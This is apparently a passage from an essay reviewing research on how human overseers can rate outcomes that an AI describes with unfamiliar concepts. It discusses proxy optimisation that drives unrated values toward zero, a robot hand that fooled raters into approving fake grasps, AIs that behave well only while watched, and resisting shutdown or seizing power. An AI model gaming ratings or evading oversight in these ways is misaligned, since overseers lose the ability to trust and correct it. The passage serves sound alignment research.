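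Two follow-ups also focus on controlling models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats new words as a substitute for fine-tuning that requires training fewer parameters. In Hewitt and colleagues' version, the model can read a new word but can't write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes that restriction by also training the numbers that determine when the model produces the word, and by using more varied questions. An AI could then use the word in its own descriptions of outcomes, which would make the word more useful to an overseer who had learned its meaning.

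### Learning from machines outside chess

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to measure whether a person has learned a model's concept. The model would teach the concept by giving examples and making up quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. The person would then predict whether the concept applies to new cases, and researchers would compare those answers with the model's. For a chess concept, the person would decide whether a new board position was an example.

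Online experiments already use parts of this design. In a study for *VisionLogic* (2025), participants see images with explanations of an AI's predictions, then predict its output for images without explanations. A control group never sees the explanations, a comparison missing from the grandmaster study. But the session takes only five to seven minutes, so it can't show whether people remember a concept the following week. Participants are also told to focus on what the AI will do and not on what they think is correct. That is the right instruction for measuring understanding, but an overseer also has to judge what is correct.

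*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a study in which 72 people each answered 18 questions about image concepts that networks had found without human labels. In some questions they picked the odd image out of five, and in others they gave a name of one or two words. These tasks test only whether people recognise a concept, which is more basic than acquiring one.

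*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to studying learning. Experts and lay people used concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on human-labelled concepts, and could change those concepts to see the effect. With accurate models, nearly 75% of the lay participants' changes involved adding or removing a concept, and their recall of the model's concepts eventually rose. Experts said they gave the model's predictions little weight and preferred their own intuition. But the participants were learning how a model used familiar concepts, which is easier than learning unfamiliar concepts.

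### The cost of a lesson

For each concept, a grandmaster tried four puzzles, studied the solutions, and tried four more. At the end, the four players still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues had limited time with the players. They suggest that longer study, or the chance to try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, might produce deeper understanding. But longer lessons would take more of an overseer's time. If an AI described outcomes with 500 unfamiliar concepts and each took four hours to learn, an overseer would need 2,000 hours, about a working year. By then, developers might have replaced the AI with one that used different concepts.

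She would also have to use the concepts together. In the grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each plan, although they note that a plan may involve several. A person might know what each of 500 concepts means and still be unable to judge an outcome that depends on how the concepts interact.

Few people may be able to learn the hardest concepts. Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004% in the world because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn from AlphaZero's examples. Other people might learn by other methods, or by working up to a difficult concept through easier ones. Chess has centuries of theory, but a new field might have no experts to start with. Experts may also be reluctant to learn if they trust their own intuition as much as the experts who used the concept bottleneck models did.

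A lesson is also hard to check when only the teacher understands the subject. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can play out the line and see where it leads. For most machine concepts, an overseer can check her answers only against the machine's own classifications. Suppose an AI teaches an overseer a concept for a certain kind of calm society by showing her fifty peaceful towns, then quizzes her on fifty more. She gets 95% right, but nobody has told her that the concept also covers towns where people are too frightened to complain. Her high score would make her confident in ratings based on a misunderstanding of the concept.

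Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the examples themselves. Schut and colleagues, not AlphaZero, chose the grandmasters' puzzles, by searching for positions that fitted a concept vector. A similar search could find the frightened towns. But someone would still have to recognise that the people in them were frightened, and the AI's description of a town might contain nothing a person could recognise as fear.

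## Building a utility function from ratings of partly understood outcomes

Even if an AI taught an overseer all its concepts, she might not know which of its predicted outcomes she preferred. But she may still rate many outcomes correctly after learning only a few of the concepts. This complicates premise 1, that a person can rate an outcome only under a description she understands, and premise 4, that what the description leaves out matters to how good the outcome is.

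### Understanding an outcome and knowing how good it is

Suppose the household robot predicts that serving lunch in the garden will remind the visiting friend of his late brother, and that the friend will be sad for an hour and then glad he talked about it. The host understands this prediction but may not know whether the outcome is better than a cheerful lunch indoors. If the robot also predicts that the cheese will make the friend ill, the host may not follow the chemistry, but he knows straight away that this would be bad.

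Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weak form. The host needs to understand the part of the description that states what matters to him, but not the part about how it comes about.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate the two abilities mathematically. They assume that a person judges a sequence of events $\xi$ by its features, such as whether the friend enjoyed the meal. The true strength of feature $\omega$ is $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, and $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes that feature. The value of the outcome is

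$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega.$$

A rater may not see all of $\xi$. Even if she does, she may be unable to work out $\lambda$. In Lang and Forré's example, she sees an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, and the feature she may be unable to work out is whether the proof is correct. She may also know every feature but be unable to turn her likes and dislikes into a number, as with the host and the lunch in the garden.

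### Ratings from someone who misreads the outcome

A person rates what she believes happened. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so they approved. If $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly a person believes feature $\omega$ is present after seeing $o$, and $R_\omega$ is how much she values that feature, her rating is $\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)R_\omega$. Lang and Forré propose that a learner model $\epsilon$ and attribute each rating to what the person believed happened instead of what actually happened.

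Suppose a rater values enjoyment at 4 and illness at −10, and the learner has to discover these numbers. She sees a clip of the friend smiling, believes he enjoyed his lunch, and rates it 4, but he was only being polite. A naive learner would assign the 4 to polite smiling, while one with access to her beliefs would assign it to enjoyment. She then sees a second clip, believes that he enjoyed the meal and fell ill, and rates it −6. The second learner can now infer that illness is worth −10, and can correctly score a meal that he hated and made him ill, although she never rated one.

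In general, the ratings determine the value of every outcome if the true feature list of each possible outcome is a weighted sum of feature lists she believed when rating. This holds even if she misreads every clip, as long as the learner has access to what she believed about each one. But if she never suspects that a feature is present, such as the friend feeling lonelier after the visit, its entry is zero in every feature list she believed. Any value of $R$ for loneliness then fits her ratings equally well.

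Lang and Forré admit that nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses. They prove that a richer model can replace an exact model of the person if its features translate linearly into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

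The framework helps most with concepts a person has but can't detect, such as loneliness in someone who is smiling. It doesn't help with alien concepts, because it defines the true value $G$ in terms of the person's own features. If she has no concept of a difference between two outcomes, that difference can't affect $G$, even if she would care about it a great deal once she understood it.

### Inferring values from the wrong concepts

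A learner can also go wrong by assuming that a person knows everything the learner knows. The position paper *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before anyone tries to align their values. Its evidence comes from an earlier study, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023).

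In its main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through some of them, but she doesn't know they are unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows concludes that she prefers fast food.

The observer is doing standard inverse reinforcement learning. For a path $\zeta$ and possible rewards $R$, it computes $P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)P(R)$, on the assumption that Alice plans with the true rules $T$ for what happens after each action. Rane and colleagues instead infer her rewards together with her own simplified version of the rules, $\tilde T$, which they call a construal:

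$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

They also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty for one step, and $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Rane and colleagues use this formula to argue that the risk can be large, but it gives only an upper limit on the loss. If $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, a person's total reward lies between −10 and 10, so no mistake can reduce it by more than 20. Yet if the person believes that an open door is locked, the last factor is 2 and the limit is 180. The formula is therefore not evidence that any loss occurs.

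The simulation is better evidence. Rane and colleagues replaced the city with three grids of square blocks. Most of each block is impassable, but a slightly lighter cell, called a notch, lets people through. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker prefers the pink goal to the yellow one but treats every block as solid. She can reach the pink goal in only one grid, so she goes to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, but the joint method inferred that she preferred pink, because a preference for pink and ignorance of notches together explain all three paths.

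Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about notches and which goal she preferred. In the hardest scenario, 70% identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four data points, one per scenario. The researchers had told participants that walkers might not notice the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but not that they would do so unprompted.

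An AI that learns from an overseer's ratings is in the observer's position, because it knows about things she doesn't. If she gives a high rating to an outcome that is terrible in some respect she has no concept of, an AI using the standard method will infer that she doesn't mind, whereas one that models her ignorance will infer nothing about that respect. This is an improvement, because an uncertain AI can be careful or ask for help, but it still can't learn from her ratings what she would want. Rane and colleagues also programmed in the possible construals by hand, and they note that real situations have countless more features.

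### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

People usually sort out such misunderstandings by talking. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes that people and AI systems do the same. In its example, a person asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text.

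A frame represents each side's interpretation by listing the attributes that matter for the task, the preferred value of each, how they depend on one another, and their priorities. The two sides then find and repair differences between their frames. Suppose a system writes quiz questions about whatever is important in a textbook passage, and a teacher finds the questions trivial. The system could show the attributes it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher could delete that attribute, ask what a student would need to know to solve a new problem, and give more weight to causes. The two sides only need to resolve differences that affect the task.

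An overseer could use the same moves to find out what an AI counts as a healthy town, but some of them depend on concepts that both sides already have. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that correcting an attribute's value works only if the other side already shares the attribute. A less direct move is to ask a designer to imagine a child looking at the poster from across a hallway, which can make text size relevant before anyone has mentioned it. An AI might similarly introduce a new concept by showing the overseer a scene in which it matters, but she would have to recognise why the scene was important.

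Subramonyam and colleagues reinterpret difficulties that users had with three existing systems, but report no experiment. They acknowledge that the mismatches they describe may not have caused those difficulties. They also say that the displayed frame is a tool for conversation and doesn't necessarily match the AI's internal processing. An overseer could therefore correct a frame until she was satisfied with it, while the AI chose outcomes on some other basis.

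### What optimisation does to an omitted variable

As with Soares's tiny dolls, an AI that searches for the highest score will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out if that raises it. Suppose an AI divides 12 units of resources among three goods, $a$, $b$ and $x$. True utility is

$$U=\ln a+\ln b+\ln x,$$

so each good matters more as it becomes scarce. The overseer understands $a$ and $b$ and rates them perfectly, but she has no concept of $x$, although she would value it if she did. Her ratings reflect only $\ln a+\ln b$.

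| $a$ | $b$ | $x$ | Rated part | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The equal split is best, but each step away from it raises the rated part, which gives the AI a reason to leave it. The last step raises the rated part by only 0.17 and lowers true utility by 4.43. The overseer would approve of that step, and none of her ratings would be mistaken as judgements of $a$ and $b$.

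Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when this has to happen. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than $L$ of them. Her true utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state $s$ is possible if $C(s)\le0$, where $C$ measures resource use and is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum, $b_i$. The robot changes the world continuously, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest possible level.

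Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one it is rewarded for. This may not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The second theorem's condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. This holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can drive true utility arbitrarily low. More precisely, for any level $u$, any continuous proxy that rises strictly with the attributes it includes, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that if the minimum $b_k$ is below $B$, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower.

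Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It fails if the goods are perfect substitutes. With $U=a+b+x$, moving resources from $x$ to $a$ and $b$ leaves the total at 12, so omitting $x$ does no harm. The condition holds if $U$ is instead the sum of the goods' logarithms. Measuring each good by its logarithm makes $U$ a plain sum, which fits the theorem exactly. No logarithm can exceed $\ln 12\approx2.48$, so if the sum is at least $u$, each one must be at least $u-4.97$. The acceptable states are therefore bounded, but $\ln x$ can fall without limit outside them.

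If $x$ could never fall below 3, the AI would stop at (4.5, 4.5, 3), where true utility is 4.11, close to the best possible. The starting point matters too. From (1, 1, 10), where true utility is 2.30, optimising the rated part raises true utility until $x$ falls to 4. True utility then declines, and drops below its starting level when $x$ reaches about 0.29. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar rise and fall in an example about a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. The early improvement could easily persuade them that the objective was good.

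The theorem supports premise 4 only if its assumptions hold. It assumes that true utility depends on every omitted attribute, so it can't show that people would value anything described by an alien concept. It also assumes that the robot can always trade one attribute for another. If the only way to produce $a$ also produced $x$, pursuing $a$ would protect $x$ even if nobody rated $x$.

People could also revise the objective as they go, as human-in-the-loop specification is supposed to allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the person always includes the attributes she currently values most relative to the resources they use, and if the robot moves slowly enough for her to react and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. But the person has to know which attributes have become scarce. At (5.5,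 5.5, 1), a little more $x$ is worth 5.5 times as much as the same amount of $a$. An overseer with no concept of $x$ would not know to add it to the objective.

### Rating only effects on things people already value

One reply to the argument is that overseers don't need to rate $x$ if it matters only through things they already value. Sotala's proposal to extend old values to new concepts was based on the same idea. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are this year's harvests of two crops, and $x$ is a soil property that only the AI understands. If $x$ matters only because it determines next year's harvests, the overseer can give the AI a reason to preserve $x$ by rating both years' harvests.

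This approach works only if the AI predicts far enough ahead. If the overseer rates ten years of harvests and the soil fails in the eleventh, her ratings give the AI no reason to prevent it. She also has to trust the AI's translation of a change in $x$ into future harvests, which she can't check until the harvests come in. As with the creatures above Flatland, the approach fails if $x$ matters in its own right.

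### Rejecting outcomes with a large untranslated remainder

An overseer could instead refuse any outcome that the AI can't mostly describe in human terms, or the AI could subtract a penalty for whatever the description omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an ideal version of this approach is safe. If the AI holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy equals true utility with those attributes fixed, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

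The penalty should apply to changes in the remainder rather than its size, because a world in which the AI does nothing also has features that people can't describe. In the example, suppose the AI maximises the rated part minus $(x-x_0)^2$, where $x_0$ is the starting value of $x$. From the equal split, the AI lowers $x$ only from 4 to 3.88, and true utility stays at about 4.16.

The same caution prevents large improvements when the starting point is bad. From (1, 1, 10), the penalty keeps $x$ at about 9.59, so true utility rises from 2.30 to only 2.64, although 4.16 is possible. An AI with such a penalty might reject a cure for a disease because nobody could describe how it worked.

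The calculation also assumes that someone can measure the change in $x$, but developers would have only a general measure of how much is missing from the human version. What is missing could be small and still include an important fact, as with the reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain difficult to require a robot to leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

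### Breaking a judgement into parts that people can check

Some proposals for overseeing advanced AI divide a hard judgement into easier ones. An overseer judging a plan for a town could ask separate questions about water, jobs and crime, and give each question to someone who understands the subject. Each person would then have less to understand, so this could help with unwieldy concepts.

But the parts have to cover everything that matters, and nobody will ask about $x$. Small errors also add up. If a judgement has 200 parts and people get each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, they have only a 13% chance of getting every part right.

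Machine-checked proofs avoid the second problem. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees could not fully certify it. In 2014, a team led by Hales completed a version that proof assistants had checked. Lang and Forré used the correctness of a proof as an example of a feature that a rater may be unable to judge. When a proof assistant has checked the proof, she can be confident in the result even if she can't follow the proof.

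She can use the result only because the statement is about spheres and space, which she understands. The program checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone had defined "arrangement" so badly that nothing satisfied the definition, the program would still accept a worthless proof.

Formal proof is even harder to apply to outcomes in the world. To prove that nobody in a town would go hungry under some plan, an AI would need a formal definition of hunger and a mathematical model of the town, and the proof could be no more reliable than the model. For $x$, nobody could even write down a statement to prove. Proof checking therefore helps people verify an AI's reasoning, however alien, only if they can express its conclusion.

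### Training a model to generalise to better evaluators

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that human feedback will be flawed and try to tell the model about the flaws. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator who judged it. When people use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training and hope the model behaves as that evaluator would want.

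In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political articles with progressive or conservative slants, stating each article's slant in the prompt. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED" on 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking about one topic from opposite political sides. Another AI model judged whether Llama's responses treated the two sides evenly.

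The other experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model has to say whether the answer is right. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ is the evaluator's suggestibility. Training used values of $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and the test used a label that meant $s=0$.

| Training | Even-handed on politics | Agreed with wrong sums |
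|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% |
| No evaluator labels | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the comparison with shuffled labels shows that the extra text alone wasn't responsible. In the political experiment, though, the labels restored less than half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training. The model was most even-handed before any of this training, although it also refused more requests then. In the arithmetic experiment, the model learned to follow the labels well in six of the nine training runs and failed in the other three, which the average doesn't show.

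The arithmetic test was also easier than it sounds. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the model got more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing, so part of its training already favoured the right behaviour. The label for $s=0$ only continued that pattern. But an overseer who has no concept of $x$ can't supply any examples in which someone rates $x$ correctly.

The method might still work if the model already has some representation of what a wiser evaluator would care about, which is the kind of latent knowledge Harris and colleagues hope to use. But the model might instead simulate a very well-informed person with today's concepts, and so behave like a more sophisticated human simulator. In these experiments, people could tell that the new label worked because they already knew the right sums and could recognise a slanted article. They would have no such check on an AI's judgement of $x$.

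### Pointing the AI at a concept in its own model

Developers could also skip the ratings and define the AI's objective using a variable they find in its world model. This is appealing because the AI's concept of what people would value might already cover $x$, even though no person has thought of $x$.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* lists several possible targets for an AI to pursue. One is human values, and another is corrigibility. A third is the process by which people work out their values, such as moral philosophy, which the AI would help complete before acting on the result. Developers might also find how the AI translates instructions into its own concepts, and make it aim for what the speaker meant. They could then fine-tune the existing system to pursue the chosen target, or keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it.

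The post questions the first target because people may be too inconsistent and confused for "human values" to refer to anything definite. The second target avoids this problem only if the process reaches a definite result. The post also calls it potentially dangerous to give an AI the aim of doing what people mean, even if that were possible, because the AI would serve whoever gave the orders.

Finding the right variable is hard for the same reason that it is hard to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. A variable for what people would value on reflection and one for what they would approve of if asked might differ only over $x$. A small error could also have large effects, because the AI would search for outcomes that score highly on the chosen variable, just as it did with the rated part of the utility function.

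### Avoiding hard optimisation

In the example, most of the damage comes from the last part of the optimisation. If the AI stopped at a rated score of 3.0, it could choose about (4.48, 4.48, 3.04), where true utility is 4.11. But limiting the score isn't enough to protect $x$, because the AI could also reach 3.0 at (4.48, 4.48, 0.01), where it wastes about a quarter of the budget and true utility is −1.61. The AI also has to avoid disturbing $x$ needlessly.

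In an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Joe Carlsmith proposes a different way to avoid hard optimisation. (He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic.) He accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly worthless to people, and he thinks the motivations of AIs built with current methods will probably remain somewhat alien. He concludes that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, by which he means without resisting shutdown, seizing power or otherwise going rogue, and shouldn't build AIs whose long-term goals would have to be exactly right.

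The motivations that matter most for this are about actions, such as an aversion to deceiving people. Carlsmith thinks they can be imperfect without causing a catastrophe. He compares them to image classifiers, which don't sort pictures quite as people do and make some mistakes no person would, but are still reliable enough for many uses. An AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be similarly strange, as long as it refused whenever it had the chance to seize it.

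This makes the overseer's task much smaller, because she no longer has to specify a utility function over all possible futures. But she still has to give instructions, and some leave a lot open. If she asks for a cure for a disease, the AI may find a thousand plans that would work but differ in ways she can't describe. Someone or something has to choose among them, and if she chooses by rating their outcomes, $x$ is missing from the ratings again. Still, a single choice among safe-looking plans does less damage than a search that keeps pushing $x$ towards zero.

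Carlsmith lists other problems his proposal leaves open. An AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that none of its aversions rules out. It might also behave well in training only because it knows people are watching. Even if its good behaviour is genuine, it has to carry over to dangerous situations unlike those in training. He thinks alien motivations make this harder, because people will be worse at predicting how they apply to new cases. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that the proposal could work, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power. If people have to rely on this with early systems, he wants them to move to a safer arrangement quickly.
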